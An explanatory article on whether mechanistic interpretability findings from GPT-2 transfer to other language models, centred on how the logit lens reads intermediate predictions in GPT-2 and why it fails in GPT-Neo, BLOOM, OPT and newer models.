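# Why findings about GPT-2's internal mechanisms may not hold in other language models

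## GPT-2 and what it means for a finding to transfer

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model takes a stretch of text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It learns to do this through training rather than following steps that someone programmed. Training sets the model's parameters (124 million of them in the smallest GPT-2), and researchers have to work out afterwards what those parameters compute. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. Many of its best-known results come from GPT-2, usually the smallest version, and may not hold in other language models.

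The logit lens, an early technique, gives one reason for doubt. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It converts the vector that a middle layer produces into token scores, as if the model had stopped there. In GPT-2 the results are often wrong but readable. For example, the middle layers of the largest GPT-2 favour "million" after the words "model with 175". But a commenter in the forum discussion *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* reports that in GPT-Neo 125M, which is almost the same size as the smallest GPT-2, the same procedure gives wildly unlikely tokens at every layer before the last.

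### From a token to a prediction

Both models are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", which makes a transformer's parts easy to follow. "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so a good model should predict "urs" next. We can trace what happens to the final "D" in GPT-2 small.

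The model first looks up "D" in its embedding matrix, which has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, one row for each token in the vocabulary. It then adds the row for "D" to a second vector of the same length, which represents the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token position and to which every layer adds its output.

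Twelve layers follow, and each makes two additions. If h is the vector on entering a layer, then:

- h′ = h + attention(norm(h))
- h″ = h′ + MLP(norm(h′))

Here "norm" is layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. It acts on the copy of the stream that goes into each sub-block. The stream itself changes only by addition from the first layer to the last.

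Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each layer, 144 in all. Each head computes a query from the current position's vector, and a key and a value from the vector at every position up to and including the current one. Queries, keys and values are each 64 numbers long. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides it by 8 (the square root of 64), and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted average of the values, and another matrix maps that average back to 768 numbers to give the head's output.

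To predict what follows the final "D", it helps to retrieve the token that followed the earlier "D". Two heads in different layers do this together. The head in the earlier layer writes into the stream at "urs" that the preceding token was "D". The head in the later layer, operating at the final "D", attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. Rai and colleagues describe this pair, called an induction circuit, from earlier work on a toy model.

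The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. The units between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons.

After the twelfth layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce 50,257 scores, called logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

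Because each sub-block adds its output to the vector, the final vector before normalization is exactly the sum of the token's embedding, its position vector and 24 sub-block outputs. Researchers can therefore ask how much a particular head contributed to the score of "urs". Most of the work on GPT-2 starts from a version of that question.

### Sizes and design choices

Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 in four sizes for *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). The paper's parameter counts contained an error that OpenAI later corrected, which is why the literature calls the small model both "117M" and "124M".

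| Model | Layers | Width of the residual stream | Parameters, 2019 paper | Parameters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 117M | 124M |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 345M | 355M |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 762M | 774M |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,542M | 1,558M |

All four GPT-2 models process at most 1,024 tokens at a time. They were trained on WebText, about 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with Wikipedia left out.

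Three of GPT-2's design choices matter for what follows. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, which means the matrix that encodes the input tokens also serves, transposed, as the unembedding. (OpenAI's code uses one variable for both, though readers of *interpreting GPT* questioned this because a popular software version gives the two matrices separate names.) GPT-2 also has learned position vectors, added once before the first layer, so information about position travels in the same stream as everything else. And OpenAI trained it with dropout, which sets a random share of the values inside the network to zero at each training step, so the network can't rely too heavily on any single value. The default share is one tenth in Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation of the most widely used software version.

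Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* documentation shows that GPT-Neo, like GPT-2, has tied embeddings and absolute position vectors, so these features probably don't explain the trouble with GPT-Neo. The models differ in that GPT-Neo's dropout defaults to zero, every other layer restricts attention to a window of nearby tokens, and its training text was the Pile, a mixture of 22 datasets.

Newer open models differ even more from GPT-2. The Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families have no learned position vectors. They rotate each head's queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so position information enters inside the attention heads instead of at the start of the residual stream. Their published configurations set dropout to zero. Of these choices, only tying remains in some of the models. Gemma 2 and the smallest Qwen2.5 models use one matrix for both input and output, while Llama 3.1 8B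 and Qwen2.5 7B use separate matrices.

### What a mechanistic finding is, and how to test one

A mechanistic finding is a claim about which parts of a network do what. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about each part's role, and test the hypothesis. The parts may be attention heads, neurons or whole layers. They may also be features, which are properties of the input that the network's internal values encode, such as "this word is an animal". A circuit is a set of parts and connections that carries out a task.

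The testing step matters because a head that attends to the right word may still have no effect on the output. Both standard tests interfere with the model while it runs.

To ablate a part of a model, a researcher replaces its output with zeros, or with the output's average over many texts, and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. The average is usually safer, because the later layers may never have received a vector of zeros in training, in which case the damage is little evidence of what the part does. A commenter in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* writes that ablating the first layer's MLP in GPT-2 ruins the model's performance, while ablating any other single MLP does not. The commenter thinks, with "medium confidence", that this MLP is in effect an extension of the embedding.

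Activation patching swaps a value in from another text. Suppose the model reads the Dursley sentence and then a copy in which the name is Dawson. The researcher saves one head's output from the first run, inserts it at the same place in the second, and checks whether "urs" becomes more likely. If it does, that head's output is enough to carry information about the name. Ablation asks the complementary question, whether the model needs the head at all. (Usage varies: *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts ablation as a kind of activation patching.)

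Neither test is foolproof. In the same forum discussion, another commenter fed GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten, and found four heads in layer 6 with the attention pattern of an induction head. Ablating one of them, head 6.1, made the predictions worse. Ablating heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 made them better, so these three look harmful on that test alone. But once 6.1 was gone, ablating the other three made the predictions worse. A head's apparent effect can therefore depend on which other heads are still active. Researchers had suspected that dropout causes networks to learn this sort of compensation. The commenter had the impression that it also occurs in models trained without dropout, but less.

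### Why GPT-2 small became the usual subject

Some of the reasons are practical. OpenAI published the weights, and anyone may download them under a permissive licence (a modified MIT licence, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium* page). The models also need little computing power. For *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott ran 36 models of up to 410 million parameters, each at 16 stages of training, on a 2022 Mac laptop. GPT-2 small is less than a third the size of the largest of these.

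GPT-2's small size also makes it practical to test every pair of heads, since its 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that, on one task, no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. The threshold was 0.9, so the three-head circuit that passed is the smallest possible. Llama 3.1 8B has about half a million pairs, and each test requires running a model about 65 times as large.

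Earlier results are another reason to study GPT-2. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary". Their explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven classes. To their knowledge, it was then the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. It gave researchers a worked example in GPT-2 small for checking new methods of finding circuits.

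Researchers also studied GPT-2 because ready-made software supported it, though this reason has weakened now that such software supports other models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used one library, TransformerLens, to run the same experiments on GPT-2 small, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Researchers in neighbouring fields also choose models partly out of habit. Four models account for 62% of the results covered by *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models. GPT-2 is one of the four, but Google's BERT has the largest share at 30%, which the review attributes partly to BERT's early availability.

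Some researchers defend the choice of GPT-2 on principle. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares GPT-2 small to the white mouse used in biology labs, arguing that the model's architecture is representative, so results from it should carry over easily to most large language models. GPT-Neo casts doubt on that assumption, because at least one GPT-2 technique breaks down in it even though it is a transformer of the same general type and nearly the same size. *MIB* includes GPT-2 small because the field has studied it so much, but warns that a smaller and less capable model may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms.

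### Four claims that can transfer

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "transfer", which covers at least four different claims.

The weakest form of transfer concerns behaviour. GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo 125M can both complete the sentence about Mary and John. Anyone can check this from the outputs, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens inside the models.

Another claim is that a method that gave trustworthy readings in GPT-2 also gives them in other models. This is false for the logit lens in GPT-Neo. Other tools transfer better. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred a sentiment detector and a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones between models by fitting a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's. The study covered 11 models, none of them GPT-2. When a method does fail,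 the mechanism may still be the same, since the second model could be taking the same steps with its vectors written in different coordinates.

Those steps are the algorithm, which is what people usually hope will transfer. The induction circuit is the standard example of one that does. Trott notes from earlier work that "find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next" describes heads in models of many sizes. This fits the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks learn the same features and circuits. The algorithm for the name task may not transfer. According to the title of the forum discussion, GPT-Neo solves the task "via composition of MLPs", whereas the GPT-2 explanation relies on attention heads. This difference is only a lead, because the commenters don't report testing it.

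The most specific claim names a component at a place, such as "head 1 in layer 6 does this". Taken literally, it has little chance of holding in a separately trained model. Trott points out that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary: shuffle them, along with their weights, and the model computes the same thing. The layer, or the relative depth, could still match. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine training runs of each that differed in the random seed. Such heads emerged at about the same point in training across runs and sizes, but their position varied considerably more. (He measured where the heads attend, which doesn't yet prove what they do.)

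The number of components can differ even between closely related models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* compares OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five copies that a Stanford project trained from different seeds. At a threshold of 0.95, the smallest sufficient set had two or three heads in the copies. In OpenAI's model it had four, at least among the 14 candidate heads that the study searched. The seed may not be the only cause, since the Stanford copies were trained on OpenWebText rather than OpenAI's WebText and scale their attention scores slightly differently in each layer.

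## How the logit lens reads GPT-2's intermediate predictions

The logit lens needs no training or extra data because it reuses the model's own final normalization and unembedding. For the lens to work in another model, that model would need to share the properties that make it work in GPT-2.

### The formula

To state the method exactly, we can treat each layer as a single step that combines its attention and MLP additions:

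- h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the residual-stream vector on entering layer l, and F_l(h_l) is everything the layer adds to it. (The attention part also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.) If W_U is the unembedding and L is the last layer, the model's actual logits are:

- LayerNorm[h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_{l+1}(h_{l+1}) + … + F_L(h_L)] W_U

The logit lens computes:

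- LogitLens(h_l) = LayerNorm[h_l] W_U

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting the contributions of all later layers to zero.

Suppose a model has a residual stream of two numbers, a vocabulary of three words and no normalization. Its unembedding gives "cat" the direction (1, 0), "dog" the direction (0, 1) and "car" the direction (−1, 0). A word's logit is the dot product of its direction with the vector in the stream. If a middle layer produces the vector (2, 1), the logits are 2, 1 and −2, and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The lens therefore gives "cat" as the provisional prediction.

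Suppose the remaining layers add (1, −1). The final vector is then (3, 0), and the model predicts "cat" with a probability of 0.95. Here the lens also predicted "cat", but with a lower probability.

Replacing the later layers' contribution with zero can bias the lens, though. If those layers add roughly (1, −1) whatever the text is, training could produce earlier layers that depend on this constant correction. A middle vector of (1, 1.5) would then become (2, 0.5), so the model would predict "cat", but the lens would give "dog". Belrose and colleagues cite this kind of dependence as one way the lens can produce nonsense.

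### What the lens showed in GPT-2

For most of the examples in *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. He printed the top guess for each token at every other layer. (He took the vectors after normalization but before the learned scale and offset, a small departure from the formula above.)

The guesses tended to pass through three phases. In the earliest layers they were often nonsense, such as "Garland". Later guesses were shallow, with the right part of speech or tone, and the ones after that were better. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". Some phases were missing for some tokens.

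Some of the nonsense may come more from GPT-2's vocabulary than from the text. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick compared vectors from inside GPT-2 small with the vocabulary and often found that the closest matches were all very frequent words or all very rare tokens. GPT-2 has a built-in bias for or against every token, positive for words like "the" and negative for odd tokens like "SolidGoldMagikarp". McCormick filtered out these matches but acknowledged that some might be meaningful.

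The top guess is only one of GPT-2's 50,257 possible tokens, so nostalgebraist also used two measures that account for more of them.

The rank measure is the position of the model's final top prediction in a middle layer's list of tokens. That prediction may not be the word that actually comes next in the text. In the three-word example, "cat" has rank 1 at the middle layer. In GPT-2 XL, the final top prediction was usually close to the top of the list by the middle of the network, even where the leading candidates were still in the wrong order.

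The KL divergence compares whole distributions. For distributions p and q it is:

- KL(p || q) = sum over all tokens of p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. In the example, the divergence of the middle reading from the final prediction, KL(final || middle), is 0.25 bits. In GPT-2 XL, the divergence from the final prediction fell fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with one large exception at the very start.

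### Where the input token goes

The exception was the step from the embedding to the output of the first layer. Before the first layer, the lens gave almost all the probability to the input token, but after one layer the reading already looked more like the final prediction than the input. nostalgebraist had expected the readings to change gradually across the layers, from resembling the input to resembling the output. He concluded that GPT-2 discards the input token immediately and works with possible next tokens from then on.

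Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, showed that the measure had exaggerated the jump. KL divergence isn't a distance, partly because it depends on the order of the two distributions. In the three-word example, it is 0.25 bits one way and 0.41 bits the other. The divergences between successive steps can also add up to less than the divergence from start to end. For three coins with a 50%, 10% and 1% chance of heads, the divergence is 0.74 bits from the first to the second and 0.21 bits from the second to the third, but 2.33 bits from the first to the third. A plot of KL divergence therefore doesn't show how far the model's prediction has moved from input to output.

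At their suggestion, nostalgebraist also compared each layer with the input. The jump after the embedding was still quick but far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a list of about 50,000. Its rank also depended on context, since the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed very differently across the layers. He added these results to the post and withdrew the description of a jump followed by smooth change.

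Another commenter found the jump unsurprising because the embedding contains information about only one token, which is a poor basis for predicting the next, while the first layer can bring in hundreds of tokens of context.

The "plasma" example shows that the lens can miss information the model still has. nostalgebraist wrote two sentences that both contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and looked at the prediction after the second "say". GPT-2 XL correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low under the lens until the last few layers. This surprised him because the repetition in the text was obvious.

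The induction circuit described earlier may explain part of this. The lens reads one position at a time, so when applied to the second "say", it can't detect any record of "plasma" stored at the earlier position until an attention head copies it across. That would explain why the word was invisible at first, though not why it appeared so late. When nostalgebraist applied the lens to the first "plasma", he found that the later layers preserved the token strikingly well. He guessed that GPT-2 preserves rare tokens so that it can copy them later, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the other passage didn't fit this pattern.

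### Why the middle layers are readable

The lens assumes that the directions for "cat" and "dog" mean the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. The training objective doesn't directly require this, because it scores only the final prediction. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why the directions might keep their meaning anyway.

One reason the vector's coordinates stay the same by default from layer to layer is the residual connection, which passes the vector on unchanged if a layer adds nothing. A layer has to do extra work to change the coordinates. This was the answer given to a commenter who asked why the order of the 1,600 coordinates should match from one layer to the next.

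The other is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers commonly apply during training. The penalty grows with the square of a weight, which favours many small changes over one large one. If a change of size 4 adds a penalty of 16, four changes of size 1 add only 4 in total. A model trained with weight decay should therefore move gradually from its input towards its output, and the vectors along the way should look like partial versions of the answer.

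Belrose and colleagues reproduce a more general argument, which other researchers first made about image classifiers. Let loss(h) be the prediction error when the final classifier acts directly on h, which is how the lens reads a middle layer. If the later layers make small changes, then approximately:

- loss(final vector) = loss(h_l) + the sum, over the later layers, of F_j(h_j) · gradient_j

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training to reduce the final loss should therefore push each layer to write in the opposite direction, which also improves the lens's predictions from one layer to the next.

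They tested this in Pythia 6.9B, a later open model. At every layer, the output pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time, and by much more than chance. But the cosine similarity between the two never exceeded 0.05 in size (1 would mean exactly the same or opposite directions), so most of a layer's output points in other directions. They also removed the layers one at a time, and only removing the first did serious damage, which fits the idea that neighbouring layers use similar coordinates.

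Residual connections can't be the whole explanation, as earlier results from Google's BERT suggested. A commenter later pointed out that Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had published nearly the same technique a few months before the 2020 post, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* They fed the vectors from every layer of BERT into its output layer. With ordinary sentences, this mostly reproduced the input. At the middle layers of most of the models they tried, more than 80% of the tokens came back correctly.

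GPT-2 behaves in almost the opposite way, probably because it was trained differently. BERT learns to restore the token at each position, so its correct output for an ordinary sentence is the same sentence, while GPT-2 has to replace each token with the one that follows.

BERT-large was an exception to the 80% figure. Under nearly the same lens, its early layers in particular gave much less accurate results than those of the smaller BERT-base, although both models have residual connections and layer normalization. Kao and colleagues concluded that these structures alone don't guarantee a readable middle layer.

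BERT also differs from GPT-2 in having an extra nonlinear layer in its output stage, whereas GPT-2's unembedding is a single matrix. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) give this difference as their more important reason for working mainly with GPT-2 medium, since their method of translating a model's weights into vocabulary items requires a linear output.

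### What tied embeddings add

GPT-2's tied embeddings also seem to help explain why the logit lens works. nostalgebraist described the shared matrix as a dictionary between tokens and vectors. Since it can be used to interpret the vectors at both ends of the stream, it seems natural that it could also be used on those in between. McCormick found that comparing vectors with the vocabulary seemed to work well in GPT-2 small, but he wasn't sure it could work at all in models with separate input and output matrices, such as Llama 3.

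The formula doesn't require the input and output matrices to be tied, because it uses only the unembedding, which the final vector has to pass through in either case. Tying does affect the reading before the first layer. In a tied model, the vector for "plasma" gives a high score to "plasma", because the lens takes the dot product of the vector with itself. This prediction is nearly always wrong, since words seldom follow themselves. The early layers have to cancel it, which may explain some of the sudden loss of the input token.

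Tying may even make the early layers harder to read. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. They fitted the best linear map between the tied model's shared matrix and each of the untied model's two matrices, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the output matrix and 0.53 with the input matrix. So the shared matrix is mainly an output matrix, even though the first layer has to use it for input.

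Lopardo and colleagues then trained a separate correction for each layer to bring its reading as close as possible to the final prediction. At the input layer, the corrected reading still diverged from the final prediction by about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The gap between the models narrowed in later layers. Tying may not explain all of the gap, because the models were also trained on different editions of the data. But the result does not support the idea that a shared matrix makes early vectors easier to read as predictions.

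### The same computation in rotated coordinates

nostalgebraist also described a model that would defeat the lens. It would compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, but each layer would first rotate the vector it received. No information would be lost, because the following layers could take the rotation into account. The middle vectors would simply stop making sense when multiplied by the unembedding.

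In the three-word example, a rotation of 90 degrees turns (2, 1) into (−1, 2). Suppose the later layers expect this and still produce (3, 0) at the end. The model's output is the same as before, but the lens now gives a different answer:

| Vector | "cat" | "dog" | "car" | Rank of "cat" | KL(final \|\| reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, original: (2, 1) | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.25 bits |
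| Middle layer, rotated: (−1, 2) | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 3 | 4.32 bits |
| Final: (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | 1 | 0 bits |

The lens now ranks "dog" first and "cat", the word that the model goes on to predict, last. Both models compute the same thing, but someone who saw only the rotated reading might conclude that the model changed its prediction from "dog" to "cat" in its later layers.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on shrinking models, proves that rotating a transformer's whole residual stream by a matrix Q leaves its output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. The adjustment multiplies the embedding matrix and every matrix that writes to the stream by Q, and multiplies every matrix that reads from the stream, including the unembedding, by the reverse rotation.

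The proof doesn't apply directly to GPT-2 because it covers a normalization that only rescales the vector. GPT-2's layer normalization also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, gives special status to the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this obstacle by folding the subtraction and the learned scale into the neighbouring matrices, without changing the model's output.

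Applying the same rotation throughout the network does not change the logit lens's readings, because the unembedding rotates too and the two rotations cancel. The lens would fail only if the rotation differed between the middle of the network and the end. That is much harder to arrange, because the residual connection carries the old vector past each layer unchanged, in the same coordinates. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, likewise notes that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share one rotation for the computation to stay exactly the same.

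A layer could still rotate a vector by adding another vector to it. To turn (2, 1) into (−1, 2), it would have to add (−3, 1), which is about 40% longer than the original vector. Weight decay discourages changes of that size. So nostalgebraist's rotating model is possible in principle, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce it.

Smaller changes of coordinates occur even in GPT-2. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) measured how much the direct reading loses in the 48-layer model. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through it and, for each layer, fitted the matrix that best turned that layer's vectors into the final ones. They then checked, on 3,000 new sentences, how often each layer's top token matched the model's final top token.

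With the fitted matrix, the token predicted from an early layer matched the model's final prediction between 28% and 45% of the time. The plain logit lens was more than 20 percentage points worse at every layer up to the 44th, so it matched at most about a quarter of the time in those early layers. The readable guesses of 2020 came from a handful of passages. On this stricter test, the plain lens's prediction often differs from the model's final one, even in GPT-2.

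The fitted matrix may be correcting for a change of coordinates, or it may be approximating some of the later layers' computation, since it was fitted to their output. Yom Din and colleagues' agreement scores can't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show why the direct reading falls short.

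## What the logit lens shows in other models

In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a note to his original post, *interpreting GPT*, about a new notebook in which he ran the lens on models other than GPT-2. These models had between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They included CTRL, from the software company Salesforce, and GPT-Neo, which the research group EleutherAI had built as an open alternative to GPT-3.

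### GPT-Neo and the extended lens

The lens worked fairly well on GPT-2 models of various sizes but mostly failed on GPT-Neo. Aryaman Arora, an interpretability researcher, described these results from the notebook in a November 2022 forum exchange. The larger GPT-Neo models had some readable layers and did better than the 125M version, but their readings were still bad. Arora attributed the failure to GPT-Neo's residual stream using very different coordinates until the last layer's computation.

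If the last layer does the conversion, a lens that keeps this layer should work better. nostalgebraist introduced such an extension:

- ExtendedLens(h_l) = LayerNorm[h_l + F_L(h_l)] W_U

The extended lens sends the middle vector into the last layer, skipping the layers in between. In the earlier three-word example, suppose every middle vector contains an extra (0, 5), five units in the direction of "dog", which the last layer removes by adding (0, −5). A vector that would otherwise be (2, 1) is then (2, 6), and the plain lens gives "dog" a probability of 0.98. The extended lens applies the last layer first, which restores (2, 1), so it returns "cat".

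The extended lens is harder to interpret in real models. Training fits the last layer to vectors from the layer just before it, so it may make the wrong correction to a vector from a much earlier layer. The last layer also has its own attention heads and MLP, so some of what the extended lens returns may be computed by the last layer rather than already present in h_l.

nostalgebraist's note says that a variant of his decoding step "dramatically helps" with some models. Belrose and colleagues call the extension only partially successful on GPT-Neo. They gave GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 layers, a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer. Even with the last layer kept, they got no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

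One commenter in the 2022 exchange thought it reasonable that the lens should need the last layer. The first MLP in GPT-2 seems to extend the embedding, so the last layer in GPT-Neo could extend the unembedding. The commenter thought this especially plausible in a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. But GPT-2 also shares the matrix and doesn't need the extension, so sharing can't be the whole reason.

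Huginn, a later model, has an output stage of this kind by design. It runs its vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly, then through two final layers that its developers call the coda. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decodes Huginn's intermediate vectors with both the plain lens and a "coda lens", which applies the two final layers before the unembedding. This approach probably suits Huginn better than GPT-Neo because each repetition in Huginn uses the same weights, which should make an intermediate vector more like what the coda normally receives.

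### A shared offset in GPT-Neo's embeddings

Arora also found that the embedding vectors of different tokens in GPT-Neo 125M were oddly similar. Their average cosine similarity was 0.960, compared with 0.225 in GPT-2 small. Taken at face value, this would mean GPT-Neo barely distinguishes one token from another at the input.

Another commenter found a simpler explanation, which is that all the vectors contain the same large constant. Write the vector for token v as:

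- e_v = m + d_v

Here m is the average of all the token vectors, and d_v is what distinguishes token v from the average. Because the d_v average to zero, the average dot product over all pairs of tokens is the squared length of m. Dividing by the squared length of a typical token vector gives a good estimate of the average cosine similarity. The commenter found that the average length of a token vector was 11.4 and the length of m was 11:

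- (11 / 11.4)² = 0.93

This matches the average cosine similarity that the commenter measured directly. After subtracting m from every vector, the commenter got an average of 0.0024, so the tokens are distinct after all. By the same rough arithmetic, each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 11 and a distinguishing part of length about 3.

The offset m can't affect the lens's output through the unembedding. The score of token v for a vector h is h · m + h · d_v. The first term is the same for every token, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

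The offset does matter when it is in the vector being read. Leaving out normalization and position, the stream for input token i starts as m + d_i. Apart from terms that are the same for every token, the score of token v is then:

- m · d_v + d_i · d_v

The first of these terms doesn't depend on the input. Using the commenter's figures, the input token gets about 9 points for matching itself (3 × 3), but a token whose vector extends one unit further along m gets an extra 11 points and outranks it. This fits what Arora saw when he multiplied the embedding matrix by the unembedding. The top result for nearly every token in GPT-2 was the token itself, while in GPT-Neo it was always the token with the longest vector.

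That explains GPT-Neo's reading before the first layer. It may also explain some of the failure in later layers, since the residual connection carries the offset forward unless a layer cancels it. Arora pointed out that the later layers have to account for the offset, which struck him as inefficient. But the commenters didn't test the explanation directly by removing the offset from the middle layers and applying the lens again.

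### Measuring bias towards particular tokens

An offset that stays in the stream would make the lens favour the same tokens whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this kind of error in GPT-Neo 2.7B. For each token v, they averaged its final probability over all positions in a large body of text, which gives p(v). They did the same for the lens's reading at layer l, which gives q_l(v). The bias at that layer is the KL divergence between the two averages:

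- bias(l) = sum over all tokens of p(v) × log[p(v) / q_l(v)]

Suppose a text has two positions and a vocabulary of two words. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 at the first position and 0.1 at the second, so each word averages 0.5. A lens that gives "cat" 0.97 at both positions has a bias of 1.55 bits. A lens that gets both positions backwards, giving "cat" 0.1 and then 0.9, has a bias of zero because its average is also 0.5. The measure detects only a constant lean towards some tokens, so an unbiased lens can still be wrong.

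In GPT-Neo 2.7B the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Belrose and colleagues kept the last layer for this measurement, so keeping it doesn't remove the problem. For comparison, the final predictions of the small Pythia 160M had a bias of 0.0068 bits relative to those of the much larger Pythia 12B, roughly 600 times less.

The bias makes it harder to interpret the readings from successive layers as a belief that the model revises as it processes more evidence, because a rational belief shouldn't change in a predictable direction. If the lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, anyone can predict that this probability will rise by the last layer, whatever the sentence is. Belrose and colleagues point out that a gambler who knew the bias could make unlimited money, on average, by betting against the lens. So when the probability of "the" rises between two layers,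 this may only mean that the lens's bias is shrinking.

The offset is in the 125M model, but the bias was measured in the 2.7B model, so it isn't certain that the offset causes the bias. A constant correction in the later layers, as in the earlier example, also produces bias, so not all bias comes from the embeddings.

### The input token in BLOOM and OPT

Belrose and colleagues found that the lens also worked poorly on two model families released in 2022: BLOOM, a multilingual family from an international research collaboration, and Meta's OPT. In GPT-Neo the lens had predicted unlikely tokens, but in more than half of the layers of BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token. At the word "an", for instance, the lens would return "an" instead of a word that might follow it. In BLOOM 560M, it also gave the input token a very high probability at many positions.

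In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token loses its top rank after one layer. Someone who had studied only BLOOM would probably have concluded that language models retain the input through most of their layers.

Neither conclusion follows directly from the readings, because the stream can contain both tokens at once. Suppose the input "dog" still contributes (0, 3) to the stream in the three-word model, and earlier layers have already added (2, 0) for the prediction "cat". The lens reads (2, 3) and gives "dog" a probability of 0.73 and "cat" 0.27. If a later layer removes the (0, 3), the model predicts "cat", which was already in the stream. A model that removed the input earlier would give a very different series of readings, even if it added "cat" at the same layer.

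BLOOM and OPT both have tied embeddings, which make the echo possible. GPT-2 has them too, but its echo largely disappears after the first layer, so the models must also differ in how their layers process the input.

Another research group used the lens to study how models process prompts containing examples with wrong answers. They found that predictions from earlier layers were often less affected by the wrong answers than the final predictions were. Belrose and colleagues note that this method can't be used on BLOOM or GPT-Neo, because the lens's predictions in those models are too poor.

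### Readings that appear late in newer models

More recent studies often find that the lens produces little readable output until the last third or quarter of a model's layers. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applied the lens to two models that accept speech as well as text, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni and Moonshot AI's Kimi-Audio. It counted a layer's reading as correct if the top three tokens included the model's final top prediction.

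In Qwen2.5-Omni, the lens was correct 40% of the time in the middle layers, and its accuracy climbed steadily towards 100% from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, the lens was never correct before layer 19, and its accuracy rose sharply at layer 21. The data and scoring were the same, so they can't explain the difference in the middle layers. Someone who compared only the last few layers would have missed this difference and thought the two models much alike.

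*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied what happens when a prompt tells a model not to use a particular word. In a model with 28 layers, numbered from 0, the logit lens gave that word almost no probability through layer 21. After that, the probability kept rising when the model used the word anyway, but peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model avoided it.

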